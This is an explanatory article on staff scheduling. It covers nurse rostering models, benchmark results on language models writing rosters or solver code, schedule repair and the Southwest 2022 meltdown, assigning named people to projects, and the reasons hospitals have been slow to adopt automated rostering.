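The survey results and the records sometimes conflicted. Nurses in the survey wanted to avoid exhausting patterns, but in the records, runs of six or more working days were associated with less sickness. Such runs were rare, and the nurses who worked them may have chosen to, so Emmanuel kept the penalty on these runs.

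In experiments on randomly generated wards, the model produced rosters that met minimum staffing levels, took account of nurses' general preferences and limited harmful shift patterns. No ward used these rosters, so the experiments don't show whether nurses would be ill less often.

### Asking a language model for a roster

A manager can also give the rules to a language model and ask it for a roster. In *Can LLMs solve complex scheduling problems?* (2024), the best model filled up to 100 shifts almost perfectly under five simple rules, but every model did much worse on larger rosters. Tests from 2026 favour having the language model write code that describes the problem to a solver, which then makes the roster.

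Goel and colleagues compared the two approaches on 15 nurse rosters with known best scores, using Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. They first described the strength of each request only in words, such as "slightly prefers", and let the language model choose the weights. In a second test, they supplied the weights.

| What the language model did | Best possible roster | Legal but worse | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
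| Wrote the roster, strengths in words | 0 | 2 | 13 |
| Wrote solver code, strengths in words | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Wrote the roster, weights supplied | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Wrote solver code, weights supplied | 14 | 0 | 1 |

Failed attempts either broke a hard constraint or produced no usable roster. The language model wrote two legal rosters itself, which were 407 and 897 points worse than the best, while the six imperfect rosters from solver code were 1 or 2 points worse. Most of those small losses probably came from guessing the weights, since they disappeared once Goel and colleagues supplied the values.

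A language model that writes a roster directly produces one entry after another, so, much like the greedy manager, it can make an early choice that leaves a later shift impossible to fill. It can work through alternatives first, but a solver does this far more systematically.

Sharma and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions*, tested 13 language models on 300 factory and project schedules. Having the models write solver code raised the share of legal schedules for ten of them and lowered it for three. Claude Opus 4.6's share rose from 4.7% to 56.7%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 57.0% to 53.3%.

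Even for GPT-5.5, the code produced better schedules when it worked. The typical legal schedule that GPT-5.5 wrote directly took 36.7% longer than the best known one, while the typical legal schedule from its code was as short as the best known one. The two figures may cover different problems, because each counts only legal schedules. Each model also had only one attempt at each problem and couldn't run its code to fix errors.

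The same researchers found that a direct request can give different results when only its wording changes. For *SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026), they described the same scheduling problems with different names, phrasing and order of rules. When they varied all three together, GPT-5.5's share of legal schedules fell from 84.0% to 61.5% on one set of 470 problems. Changing the order alone had no such effect on GPT-5.5, but it changed how often five of the other models broke rules. For a solver, the order of the rules never changes which schedule is best.

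The models tested in *SCHEDBench* produced legal rosters for an average of 97% of the easy problems from the first nurse competition, 62% of the medium ones and 1.7% of the hard ones. A manager who tries a chatbot on a small team could therefore overestimate how well it would handle a large ward.

Coding agents, which are language models that can run and correct their own programs, have since written the solvers themselves. Albrecht, Frazzon and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances*, gave Claude agents factory scheduling problems that no one had fully solved. The agents could use only free tools and their own code. An agent's solver came within 1.8% of the lower bound on each of ten problems with 100,000 operations. Two commercial solvers, given the same time on the same computer, ended 2.4% to 5.8% above the bound.

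In another set, a tabu search written by an agent improved the best known schedules for 11 of 32 open problems. A commercial solver still did better on one group of problems involving transport robots. Staff, unlike machines, need rest and request days off, so these results don't transfer directly to rosters. But they suggest that an employer doesn't need expensive software or a specialist to get a strong search method.

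The description of the problem can still contain errors. On other optimisation problems, Goel and colleagues found that when a language model's answer was wrong, it looked better than the true optimum about twice as often as it looked worse, usually because the model had left out a rule. An employer can catch such errors with a separate program that checks the finished roster against every rule, as Albrecht and colleagues did for every schedule. The check takes a fraction of a second, however long the search took. But someone has to write the checker from the original rules, because one based on the solver's code may repeat its omissions.

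### Repairing the schedule

Schedules usually change after they are made. Suppose the best schedule for Ana, Ben and Cai puts Ana on the late shift, Ben on the early shift and Cai on the night shift, and then Cai falls ill. Dee, who had the day off, can come in. Her penalties are 3 for the early shift, 1 for the late shift and 9 for the night shift.

If Dee takes the night and nothing else changes, the total is 13. A solver that starts from scratch can reduce it to 11 by moving Ana to early and Ben to the night, and giving Dee the late shift. This lowers the total by 2 points but changes the plans of two people who weren't affected by Cai's illness.

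To prevent this, an employer can add a penalty for every published shift that the repair takes away from someone. In the integer programme, the number of these changes is

$$C = \sum_{(n,d,s)\ \text{published}} (1 - x_{n,d,s})$$

The sum excludes shifts that absent employees can no longer work. If the penalty for each change is more than 1 point, the solver keeps Ana's and Ben's shifts the same and assigns Dee the night shift. The formula doesn't count Dee's lost day off, so the employer needs a separate penalty for calling in employees on their days off.

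There are good reasons to change few shifts, even when changing more would produce a better schedule on paper. Late changes disrupt employees' plans, may require extra pay, and can leave someone too little rest before the next shift.

A repair also depends on people hearing about it and agreeing. If each person has a 95% chance of answering the phone and accepting, a repair that involves ten people has only about a 60% chance of working without further changes, and the next shift may start before those changes are made.

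Solvers can save time by recomputing only part of the schedule, such as the next three days and the nurses with the missing skill. Some employers also keep staff on standby, which costs money on quiet days but makes repairs simpler.

Airlines have the hardest version of this problem. Anbil and colleagues noted in 1998 that planners could wait hours for a monthly crew plan but needed a legal repair within minutes of bad weather or a mechanical fault. The repair must also account for which aircraft are available and which flights to cancel. A delayed crew may reach its legal limit on working hours while it waits, which may rule out a repair that was legal two hours earlier.

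### Southwest Airlines in December 2022

A winter storm shortly before Christmas 2022 disrupted airlines across the United States, but Southwest took much longer than its rivals to recover. It cancelled 16,900 flights and stranded more than two million passengers, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023).

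Southwest's chief operating officer, Andrew Watterson, told a US Senate committee in February 2023 that late cancellations had overwhelmed the airline's process for reassigning crews. Its software could plan changes to future flights but not handle the growing backlog of changes to flights whose departure times had passed. Staff had to match crews to flights by hand, and new cancellations kept making their work obsolete.

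The backlog grows whenever disruptions arrive faster than schedulers can repair them, however good each repair is. As it grows, the records become less accurate, and the system may show a crew in Denver when it never left Chicago. A solver working from those records will produce plans that nobody can carry out. Cancelling many flights at once can then be the quickest way to recover, because it gives the airline time to locate its crews and restart from a schedule it can fly.

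The official findings are mainly about how Southwest treated its passengers. The department imposed a $140 million penalty for violating consumer protection law, which included failing to notify more than a million passengers properly about delays and cancellations and failing to pay thousands of refunds promptly (Travel Weekly, *DOT fines Southwest a record $140 million for operational meltdown*). As part of the settlement, the department closed a separate investigation into the airline's holiday schedule. Southwest disputed many of the findings and blamed "unanticipated operational challenges" caused by the storm (Fortune, 2023).

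The penalty therefore doesn't establish how much of the collapse came from the software and how much from the weather, staffing or the flight schedule. Southwest's later spending suggests that repairing crew schedules was a serious weakness. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2025) noted in an order that the airline had since invested over $1 billion in its operations and made major improvements to how it manages crews.

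## Assigning named people to projects and tasks

On the surgical ward, several nurses can usually take the same night shift, and the roster is almost as good whichever of them works it. A consulting firm moving a bank's customer records to a new system has less choice. Perhaps four of its people could lead the work, but one is much better than the others, and the leaders of two other projects want her in the same month.

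In the 2000s IBM built software to assign its professionals to client projects. Much of a services company's revenue depends on which professional goes to which client, and *Optimatch* (Richter, Naveh and colleagues, 2008) uses constraint programming to assign such employees, treating them as "non-interchangeable", unlike the workers in ordinary shift scheduling. By 2010 IBM's service organisations were using such a tool, according to Asaf, Eran and colleagues (2010) in *Applying Constraint Programming to Identification and Assignment of Service Professionals*. The researchers valued being able to add or change rules easily, because each client's position has its own requirements. They claimed "strong business results", but their summary gives no figure, so the case is better evidence that companies can use such tools than of how much they gain.

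### From a project description to a name

Someone first has to describe the work: the skills it needs and at what level, the start date, the likely length and the hours per week. Project leaders tend to ask for more than the work needs. For example, a request for "a senior person with banking experience" rules out a junior employee who has done the same kind of migration twice for insurers.

The firm then estimates how well each person fits. Ratings from colleagues and bosses reflect friendships and grudges as well as skill, and people misjudge themselves. Project results are more objective, but there are few of them for each person. Someone who succeeded on both of their two projects has a 100% success rate, higher than the 90% of someone who succeeded on 18 of 20. A common correction adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each record, which changes the rates to 75% and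 86% and puts the more experienced person ahead.

Suppose the firm has two projects and two people, and estimates each person's chance of doing each project well.

| | Bank migration | Retail forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Maya | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Tom | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The best match on these figures sends Maya to the bank and Tom to the retailer, for a total of 1.7, against 1.3 the other way round. But both have done that kind of work for years and want to learn something new. The firm can include this in the objective function:

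$$\text{maximise } \sum_{i,j} (f_{ij} + \lambda g_{ij})\,x_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is 1 if person $i$ gets project $j$, $f_{ij}$ is the estimated fit, $g_{ij}$ is 1 if the project would teach the person something new, and $\lambda$ is the weight on learning. The swap scores higher once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.2.

The solver also has to keep each person's assignments within the hours they have left, which is harder than on a ward because projects often overrun. If a project needs five people and each has an 80% chance of finishing their previous work on time, there is only a 33% chance that all five can start on the planned day.

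Project leaders then negotiate over the assignments, because each answers for one project and has little reason to care about the total across all projects. If the retailer's project leader insists on Maya, the planner can fix her to that project, solve again and show everyone what the other projects would lose. The leader may still get her, for instance because the client has threatened to leave.

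### Sharing out a day's work among financial analysts

Before investment funds publish the value of their shares at the end of each trading day, analysts have to check the trading data for errors. In *Optimising task allocation to balance business goals and worker well-being*, Duckworth, Zlatev and colleagues (2025) built a model that divides these checks among analysts.

It estimates how long a task will take by multiplying the average time for that type of task by the task's complexity and dividing by the analyst's efficiency. For example, suppose a type of task takes two hours on average. If a task of that type is 1.5 times as complex as usual and the analyst is 20% more efficient than average, the estimate is 2 × 1.5 / 1.2 = 2.5 hours.

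The model then calculates each analyst's chance of finishing everything in the time available. In the test data, one type of task takes two hours on average, with a standard deviation of 20 minutes. An average analyst with seven hours free has a 96% chance of finishing three of them. Adding a half-hour task lowers the chance to about 80%, and adding an hour-long task as well lowers it to 22%. In the model, these lower chances weigh heavily against piling work on the fastest person, which a simple search for the lowest total time might do.

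Duckworth and colleagues represent well-being by two more quantities. One is the probability that an alert is a real error, on the assumption that analysts find false alarms repetitive and unrewarding. The other is the analysts' own rating of each type of task, adjusted for people who rate everything highly or everything poorly. The score for a whole allocation is

$$U = \prod_{a} C_a R_a P_a$$

where, for analyst $a$, $C_a$ is the chance of finishing, with less weight on low-priority tasks, $R_a$ is the average probability that the alerts are real, and $P_a$ is the average preference. Because the formula multiplies the analysts' results together, one person with a hopeless workload pulls the whole score towards zero, whereas in a sum the others could make up for it.

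The researchers used a genetic algorithm to find a good allocation. It starts with 500 random allocations, combines and randomly alters the better ones, and repeats this for 50 rounds. In a test with 65 tasks and 10 analysts, they compared it with two simulated managers. One gave each task to the most efficient analyst until that person was overloaded, then moved to the next. The other gave everyone about the same number of tasks. The algorithm's allocations were fairer and raised the chance that all ten analysts would finish by a factor of at least ten million.

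That number is less impressive than it sounds because it comes from multiplying the analysts' chances of finishing. If each of ten analysts goes from a 10% chance to a 50% chance, the product becomes almost ten million times larger. The simulated managers were also crude, since they ignored the length of every task, which few real managers would do. The researchers developed the model with records from a large asset manager but, for privacy, published only tests on simulated data. They did not ask analysts whether they felt better.

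Despite these scores, Duckworth and colleagues want the resource manager to have the final say. They argue that people trust a system more when a person decides, and that managers know things that are difficult to model. A manager may see that a task is more urgent than labeled, or that an analyst can't do a certain task for a reason missing from the data. That reason can then become a new constraint in the model. They accept that a manager's changes will probably lower the model's score, but expect it to remain well above that of current practice, though their tests didn't include any such changes.

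### Workers who reach different decisions

In some jobs, the choice of worker affects what is decided as well as how quickly. An American car insurer sends unusual or risky applications to underwriters, who accept or reject them. The company assigned these applications at random, although its leaders suspected some underwriters were more cautious than others.

Stratman, Boutilier and Albert (2024), in *Decision-Aware Predictive Model Selection for Workforce Allocation*, used these records to predict how each underwriter would decide. Their model maximises

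$$\sum_{i,j} p_{ij}\,v_j\,x_{ij}$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability that underwriter $i$ accepts policy $j$, and $v_j$ is the policy's expected profit. If a policy should earn $500, an underwriter with an 80% chance of accepting it is worth $400 to the company and one with a 40% chance only $200. If the policy should lose $500, the cautious underwriter is the better choice.

Each underwriter had made few decisions, which made prediction difficult. The researchers tried a separate predictor for each underwriter, one for each of six groups with similar habits, and one for everybody. They measured accuracy as the share of pairs in which a predictor ranked an accepted policy above a rejected one, so guessing would score 0.5. They then assigned a month's 1,187 policies to 53 underwriters and calculated the gain in expected profit over random assignment.

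| Predictor | Accuracy | Calculated gain in profit |
|---|---|---|
| One per underwriter | 0.62 | 12.1% |
| One per group | 0.67 | 10.7% |
| One for everybody | 0.72 | 8.4% |
| Best choice for each underwriter | – | 12.9% |

The most accurate predictor gave the smallest gain. Stratman and colleagues explain that it captured what underwriters have in common, while the assignment depends on how they differ. This is plausible, but the calculation also favours noisy predictors. The company did not reassign any policies, so the gains are calculated from the predictions themselves. A solver picks the matches with the highest predicted profit, and some of these will look good only because the prediction is wrong. Predictors based on less data produce more of these errors. The last row has a further advantage, because the solver could choose whichever predictor made each underwriter's assignments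 look most profitable.

Choosing the underwriter most likely to agree with the company's estimate of a policy's profit also removes much of the value of a second opinion when that estimate is unreliable. If the estimate is reliable, the company could decide by it without asking an underwriter.

### A trial in Peru's environmental agency

Managers at Peru's environmental enforcement agency used to decide which legal analyst handled each case against a company. In the second half of 2023, the agency had a large backlog and had hired dozens of temporary analysts. It randomly assigned analysts either to keep getting cases from a manager or to get a list of cases from an algorithm. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) followed 95 analysts and 1,405 cases in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*.

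The algorithm used each case's complexity, legal deadline and expected processing time, and the analysts' capacity. It spread the work evenly but did not account for skill or experience. Doing so for every analyst would have been difficult, because the agency had not yet hired 34 of them when it ran the program.

Analysts finished about 40% of all cases by the end of the year. Assignment by the algorithm lowered this share by about 5 percentage points. The evidence for a real difference is moderate, since a gap at least this large would appear in about 7% of such trials if the algorithm had no effect. Ferreira and Cermeño León found no clear effect on fines or appeals, which suggests that analysts assigned by managers did not finish more cases by doing careless work.

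The likely reason is that managers gave hard cases to experienced people. In their group, an experienced analyst's case was about 15 percentage points more likely to be complex than an inexperienced colleague's. In the algorithm's group, the difference was only 3 points. The algorithm also worsened results mainly on complex cases and made almost no difference on simple ones.

The agency's personnel records included years of experience, so a better algorithm could have used this part of the managers' knowledge. How well someone writes or copes with a deadline, which team leaders knew from daily contact, would have been harder to include. The managers had fewer analysts to place than usual during the trial and may have chosen more carefully, so the result could overstate their advantage.

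The software also displayed a suggested completion date for a random selection of cases, and analysts were about 4 percentage points more likely to finish those cases on time. The benefit appeared mainly among cases that managers had assigned, although the difference between these and the other cases could be due to chance. An agency could therefore use software to plan the dates and let managers assign the cases, at least until its records contain more information about its staff.

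### When workers prefer an algorithm

Peru's algorithm divided work more equally, and some earlier research suggested that this alone might make people work harder. Ferreira and Cermeño León found no sign of this effect. The algorithm did no better in teams with unequal caseloads than in others. Cases and analysts differ so much that an equal share is a poor measure of fairness.

The strongest evidence that fairness matters comes from simpler work. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) reports a 15-day experiment in 2019 at a warehouse of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, where workers collected products from shelves using "pick lists" of typically about 20 items. The researchers randomly divided workers into two groups. Half scanned a barcode and received their lists from a machine. The other half received theirs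 from a person who, according to Washington University's Olin Blog, "secretly followed the assignments from the same algorithm". The researchers could therefore separate the effect of who workers thought had chosen their work from the quality of the assignments.

Workers who dealt with the machine rated the process as fairer by 0.94 to 1.02 standard deviations, a large difference. They also picked 17.9% more efficiently, or 15.6% after allowing for differences in workers, time of day and workload. The effect lasted beyond the first day, so novelty is unlikely to explain all of it. A second experiment with other workers at Alibaba gave similar results.

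UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap* reports that the first experiment had only 50 workers, although they completed nearly 4,500 lists. The workers most sensitive to fairness improved the most. Before the experiment, workers had taken printed lists from a pile on a table, so even the human distributor was new to them. They may have suspected a stranger of favouritism where they would not have suspected a trusted supervisor.

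Other studies have found that workers respond badly to management by AI. According to *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025), the positive results come from settings where workers value consistency and impartiality, particularly when they expect human managers to be biased. A warehouse worker wants the same treatment as everyone else, but a consultant may want her manager to notice that she is unusually good with difficult clients. She could take an automatic assignment as a sign that nobody has noticed this skill.

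### People who have worked together before

So far, each person's fit has not depended on who else is on the project. Huckman, Staats and Upton (2009), in *Team Familiarity, Role Experience, and Performance*, tested whether it should, using records from an Indian software services company. They measured a team's familiarity by how often its members had worked together before, averaged over all pairs:

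$$F = \frac{\sum_{i<k} w_{ik}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Here $n$ is the team size and $w_{ik}$ is the number of earlier projects that members $i$ and $k$ shared. Teams with higher familiarity performed better. Experience in a particular role also helped, but years at the company had no consistent relationship with performance.

Replacing one person can sharply lower this measure. If four people have done four projects together, their familiarity is 4. If a newcomer replaces one of them, only three of the six pairs have worked together before, so it falls to 2. A solver that adds up individual scores does not count this loss and may break up a good team for a slightly higher total. To avoid that, the objective function needs a term for each pair, which makes the calculation much larger.

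Managers may keep a team together because it is already doing well, so the records can't fully separate the effect of familiarity from the effect of managers' choices. Giving familiarity too much weight would also leave new employees without a team.

### An agent that learns from replies

Many of these estimates depend on information that firms don't have in a usable form. A language model can collect some of it from ordinary conversation. *StaffPro* (Maritan, 2025) describes an agent that builds a profile of each person's skills and preferences as it assigns people to projects.

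A supervisor describes the tasks and sets the goals, some as formulas and some in plain words, such as giving people work they enjoy. A language model scores each candidate on the goals written in plain words and adds a short reason. A conventional scheduling program then uses all the scores to produce a schedule that meets the hard constraints.

The agent sends the proposal to the workers, who can accept or object and explain why. Supervisors rule on the objections. From a reply such as "I'd rather not do another tax project", the language model extracts a rating, in this case a dislike of tax work, and stores it with its date and source. The profile is a weighted average of these ratings:

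$$\hat\theta \propto \sum_h \gamma^{\,k-h}\,\alpha\,\ell_h$$

Each $\ell_h$ is a rating from time $h$, and $k$ is the present. If $\gamma$ is below 1, older ratings count for less. For skills, $\alpha$ gives more weight to sources that supervisors consider reliable. Supervisors can trace each rating back to the original comment and correct it.

Maritan tested the agent on 20 simulated consultants and 3,000 tasks. A language model with separate instructions wrote most of the consultants' replies, with errors and personal biases added. The agent started with empty profiles. Over time it asked fewer questions, its skill estimates became more accurate and its assignments improved. Random errors averaged out, but biases did not, because a colleague who always underrates someone does so in every review. The errors in the skill estimates fell sharply only after Maritan removed the biases from the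 simulation.

These results show that the parts work together under favourable conditions. The simulated consultants never lied about their preferences, whereas a real one might claim to dislike tax work to avoid a particular client. The simulation scored assignments on skill match, compatibility and variety within the team, all of which the agent was trying to maximise. It also accepted the first feasible schedule every time, so it didn't test the negotiation with supervisors, which may take longer than everything else in a real firm.

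### Work that nobody gets the chance to do

Even after scheduling thousands of tasks, the agent had not learned some of the imaginary consultants' preferences, because it had never offered them the relevant kind of work. The same thing can happen with skills. Tom's estimated fit for the bank migration is 0.6, but he has never done one, so the figure is a guess. If the true figure is 0.85, the firm won't find out as long as Maya, at 0.9, gets every migration. Her record grows with each one, but she may tire of them, and if she resigns, the firm will have nobody with migration experience.

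Machine learning researchers call this the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. An option that looks second best produces no new evidence unless someone tries it. The insurer had avoided this problem by accident because it assigned policies at random, so its records showed how cautious underwriters judged both good and bad policies. If it adopted the optimised assignments, cautious underwriters would see mostly bad policies, and later predictions about how they judge good ones would rest on increasingly old data.

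A firm can correct for this by adding a bonus to the scores of people it has little evidence about. A simple version adds $c/\sqrt{n+1}$ to a person's estimated fit, where $n$ is the number of similar projects the person has done. With $c$ at 0.6, Tom's score for the migration rises from 0.6 to 1.2. Maya has done eight migrations, so her score rises only from 0.9 to 1.1, and Tom gets the next one. After that, his bonus shrinks to about 0.42, and his estimated fit starts to reflect how he did.

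The formula counts a failed migration as useful information, but the bank would not. A firm can limit the risk by trying people out on internal or short projects first, or by paying for Maya to check Tom's work for a few hours each week.

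## Why organisations have been slow to adopt it

Hospitals never use most of the nurse rostering methods that researchers publish. In *Nurse Scheduling*, Kellogg and Walczak (2007) checked whether hospitals had used 50 methods published between 1985 and 2005. They read the articles, surveyed people by e-mail and telephone, and searched an industry database and a software catalogue. Hospitals had used 15 of the methods, or 30%. Nine of the 15 had run in only one hospital or one ward, and Kellogg and Walczak could confirm that only six were still in use in 2007.

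Research could also reach hospitals through commercial software, but Kellogg and Walczak found very little academic involvement in these products. Only two of the 15 methods had led to commercial packages. Vendors rarely disclose how their software works, so some may have used published ideas without the researchers knowing.

Hospitals in Europe had put more of this research to use than hospitals in the United States. Kellogg and Walczak suggested that European hospitals more often belong to universities, while many for-profit American hospitals are unwilling to try unproven methods. This may explain which hospitals try a new method, but it doesn't explain why hospitals stop using one.

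The 30% is a share of methods, not of hospitals, and researchers develop some methods only to test an algorithm. In 2013, Van den Bergh and colleagues reviewed research on all kinds of staff scheduling. Employers had applied the methods in 46 (23%) of the 196 papers that used real data, so the gap isn't limited to theoretical work or to nursing.

### Hospitals that own the software but roster by hand

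For years, England's National Health Service has pressed its hospitals to use electronic rostering. Lord Carter, who reviewed the service's productivity for the government, recommended in 2016 that every trust adopt it. According to Drake, Carter called trusts' use of these systems "immature". NHS England's *E-rostering the clinical workforce* (2020) notes that Carter's 2016 and 2018 reviews found that trusts did not always use the systems to their full potential. The government has also funded the effort, as it announced in *£7.5 million to digitally schedule shifts and save NHS staff time*.

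NHS England and NHS Improvement's *E-rostering the clinical workforce* (2019) defines five levels of use, from 0 to 4. A trust may own the software and still be at level 0, because level 1 requires at least 90% of employees to be on the system and an automatic link to payroll. The software doesn't have to generate rosters until level 2, and a person must still check and approve each one. In July 2018, 43% of acute and community trusts were at level 0. Trusts deployed 59% of their clinical staff through an electronic system, but this could include nurses whose managers had typed in every shift. NHS England's *Workforce deployment software survey* (2025) still asks trusts how fully they use the software, as well as how many staff it covers.

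Kerr and Timony's *Review of an Automated Rostering System from a Nurse Manager's Perspective* reports a 2007 audit at their own hospital, the 600-bed Mater in Dublin. The hospital's software drafted rosters from staff requests, skills and the number of nurses each shift needed. Forty of the 50 people who made rosters with it answered a questionnaire. Two-thirds of respondents adjusted the draft by hand, and 32% entered more than half of the roster themselves. A third finished a roster within an hour, and another third took between a day and a week.

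Jobson's *Explaining the Responses of Front Line Managers*, a doctoral thesis at Kingston University, examines 15 wards of an NHS mental health trust. On 30 August 2010, the scheduling software had set between 0% and 60.7% of permanent staff's hours, with a median of 42.6%. None of the 15 ward managers considered it an acceptable way to produce workable rosters.

The results were similar at the first Irish hospital to pilot HealthRoster, the system used on the wards Drake studied. *Evaluation of the Implementation Process of E-Rostering System in Letterkenny University Hospital* (Hasson, Slater and colleagues, 2018) followed three of the hospital's units over 24 months. The software never set more than 38% of a unit's roster, although the vendor suggests about 60%. It set none of the roster in the children's unit, because the nurses chose their own shifts.

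Researchers, managers and vendors give four main explanations for this slow adoption: the models leave out important factors, the software costs too much to connect and maintain, managers have little to gain, and staff or unions object.

### Models of the wrong problem

According to Drake, even after four decades of research, operations management has little to offer wards that want faster, safer, fairer or more effective rosters. Researchers usually start from known rules, while ward managers also have to negotiate exceptions and fix the roster after it is published. If this mismatch is the main obstacle to adoption, managers are likely to rewrite the software's rosters even when they like the software and it is properly connected to other systems.

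In Dublin, the scheduling software was linked to payroll and 85% of its users preferred it to paper, yet most changed the rosters it produced. Kerr and Timony did not measure whether the changes improved the rosters.

The managers in Jobson's study said the software did not keep apart staff who clashed or account for unofficial working patterns. It could not move nurses temporarily to another ward or give a registered nurse the duties of an unregistered one. It also measured demand by the ward's budgeted staffing, although the ward needed fewer nurses when patients went home for a few days.

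Researchers have also paid less attention to revising rosters than to creating them. At Letterkenny, managers changed an average of 16% to 25% of each unit's roster after approving it. A mathematically perfect roster loses much of its value if the manager has to change a fifth of the shifts. When Eveborn and Rönnqvist (2004) introduced a scheduling system at a zoo, a mail-order company and a telephone bank, they concluded that producing a schedule quickly mattered more than guaranteeing the best one.

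But a solver could have handled many of the missing rules. It can keep two people apart or, as at Netherlands Railways, limit monotony. In Jobson's trust, one manager had kept her ward's rules very simple because she understood that more rules would make the rota harder for the computer to produce. She later complained that there were "not enough rules in it". A better algorithm would not have helped in this case, because the software had an incomplete description of the ward.

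A hospital can also change its working practices to suit the software. According to *Making the system sweat*, a feature by HFMA, an association of healthcare finance staff, the Royal Devon and Exeter trust could not get automatic rostering to work because staff made too many individual requests. The trust had already given all wards the same starting and finishing times. It then reassessed how many staff each shift needed and with which skills, and limited how many could be on leave at once. On most wards, about 80% of staff eventually worked 12-hour shifts, which made automatic rostering easier.

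The trust says staff asked for these long shifts, but in Emmanuel's records from two other English trusts, a high share of long shifts was linked to more sickness absence. Simplifying a roster for the software can therefore make it worse for the staff who work it.

### The cost of connecting and maintaining the software

Set-up costs are hardest for small groups to recover, because someone has to collect and test the rules whether a solver schedules 30 people or 3,000. American Airlines saved about 1.5% of its crew costs, or $20 million a year, and at that rate would have recovered set-up costs of $10 million in six months. A hospital ward whose nurses cost £1.2 million a year would save £18,000 at the same percentage, so it would need more than a year to recover set-up costs of £20,000. A hospital with 40 wards may have to collect 40 different sets of rules.

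The time managers save adds little to the total saving. Most of the roster makers interviewed in Australia had one day a month for rostering. If software halved that, each ward would gain six working days a year, which a hospital could easily use up correcting staff records and training new managers.

If costs are the main obstacle, large employers should adopt first, and systems should decline when the money for introducing them runs out. The second prediction fits what Maria Nicholson of NHS Professionals, the health service's staff bank, told a conference. Some trusts invested heavily in a team to introduce electronic rostering and then expected the system to "run itself", according to *Poor e-Roster Training Leads to High Stress*. Ward managers received little training, and their superiors blamed them when something went wrong. High upkeep costs would also help explain why so few of the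 academic methods lasted, since university departments are badly placed to train users and update software for years.

Linking rosters to other systems was also difficult. In Jobson's trust, the project board closed down without installing the planned links to payroll and personnel records. At Letterkenny, the team postponed a tool for matching staff to patients' needs, partly because linking the roster to the hospital's existing systems took so much work. People involved in the project recalled no economic evaluation beforehand, so the hospital may not have known whether the savings would cover the cost of this work.

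These costs explain why a hospital might not buy the software, but they don't explain why a manager who already has it avoids the automatic function. After the Dublin hospital had paid for its payroll link, a third of users were still entering most of the roster by hand.

Hospitals may have been slow to adopt automated scheduling partly because they can save a good deal without letting software make the roster. The finance director of the Northern Lincolnshire and Goole trust told HFMA that better use of electronic rostering had saved an average of £60,000 a year on each of ten wards. Most of the saving came from making sure that staff worked all their contracted hours and from avoiding extra pay. Much of that work depends more on accurate records than on a scheduling algorithm. The figure is the trust's own, and the trust also increased its use of automatic rostering over the same period,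 so records may not explain all of the saving. But if they explain most of it, a trust has much less reason to persuade its managers to let software make the roster.

### What managers gain and lose

Ward managers have to supply the rules, correct the software's mistakes and answer to staff for the schedule, while most of the savings go to the hospital. They may also lose control over who works when. Managers would therefore probably use the features that help them run the ward and avoid those that hand decisions to the software or to senior managers.

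The Dublin managers' answers fit this pattern. Asked about the system's main benefit, 29% named its reports, 27% the ease of finding information and 21% the ability to track leave. They valued it mainly for its records, and many still made most of the roster themselves.

Jobson's study is the strongest evidence for this explanation. Ten of the 15 managers found the system easy to use, but four of those ten let it set less than a quarter of hours, so difficulty with the software doesn't explain their low use. The trust had also wanted service managers, who each supervise several wards, to give every roster a second approval. When Jobson checked the records, no service manager had approved any of the 15 wards' upcoming rosters. Ward managers had still assigned their staff for at least the next four weeks, much as they did before the software.

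They also doubted that the software would solve their most urgent problems, including a shortage of permanent nurses. All of them thought senior managers wanted it to cut spending on agency staff. The project leader said ward managers felt that "control has been taken away from them".

Some of this evidence has other explanations. No ward manager in the study used the system's performance reports, but their training had not covered them. Paper was also faster for some tasks. One manager could swap two shifts on paper in seconds with correction fluid, but on the computer had to log in, find the right page and wait. At Northern Lincolnshire and Goole, the share of the roster made automatically rose from 8% to more than 40%, and the trust's clinical lead attributed much of the increase to a faster version of the software. If managers had only wanted to protect their authority, a faster program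 would have made little difference.

Many managers would also be glad to do less rostering. In *Getting staffing levels right*, an article by the Royal College of Nursing, the nurses' union, Liz Rix, chief nurse of another English trust, recalled making rosters at the kitchen table on Sunday afternoons and called it "a chore". In *Developing nurse and midwife centred rostering principles using co-design*, a study of only three health services in one Australian state, managers did not reject software itself, but they were frustrated with their current systems and wanted more efficient ones.

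Software can even make it easier for managers to refuse requests. One manager in Jobson's study told staff who asked for an impossible shift to "blame the system". This avoids an argument, at least until staff find out that managers can change the schedules the system produces.

For hospital wards, the evidence best supports the view that adoption has been slow because the software is missing ward rules and managers have weak incentives to use it. A manager who gains little from automatic rostering has no strong reason to spend days explaining the ward's rules to a software team. The software then produces poor rosters, so the manager has good reason to keep rewriting them.

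### Objections from staff and unions

Nurses can resist a roster by swapping shifts or calling in sick, even when their manager accepts it. But airlines suggest that staff distrust is not the main cause of slow adoption. If it were, software would spread last where unions are strong, yet airlines were among the first employers to schedule by computer, and their crews are heavily unionised in many countries.

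At Air New Zealand, representatives of the flight attendants' union defined how the software would measure the quality of a roster. The airline's planners also worked closely with the crews and managers affected. Building a roster for the largest group, 1,500 flight attendants, had taken two people several days, and the software cut this to several hours. The case shows that a union can help design the software instead of opposing it, though it doesn't prove that the union's involvement made the project succeed.

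Health unions don't uniformly oppose the software either. The article in which Rix appears is largely favourable, and an official of the Irish nurses' union sat on the advisory group for the Letterkenny evaluation. The train crews who went on strike at Netherlands Railways objected to the new working rules, not to the use of a computer.

Staff may have good reasons to object to a particular system. In Jobson's trust, nurses had to submit requests for days off much earlier than before, and nobody had consulted them. At Letterkenny, 203 staff, about a third of those invited, answered a survey. Most found the system easy to use, but they were uncertain of its benefits, and half thought it did not work well in the hospital.

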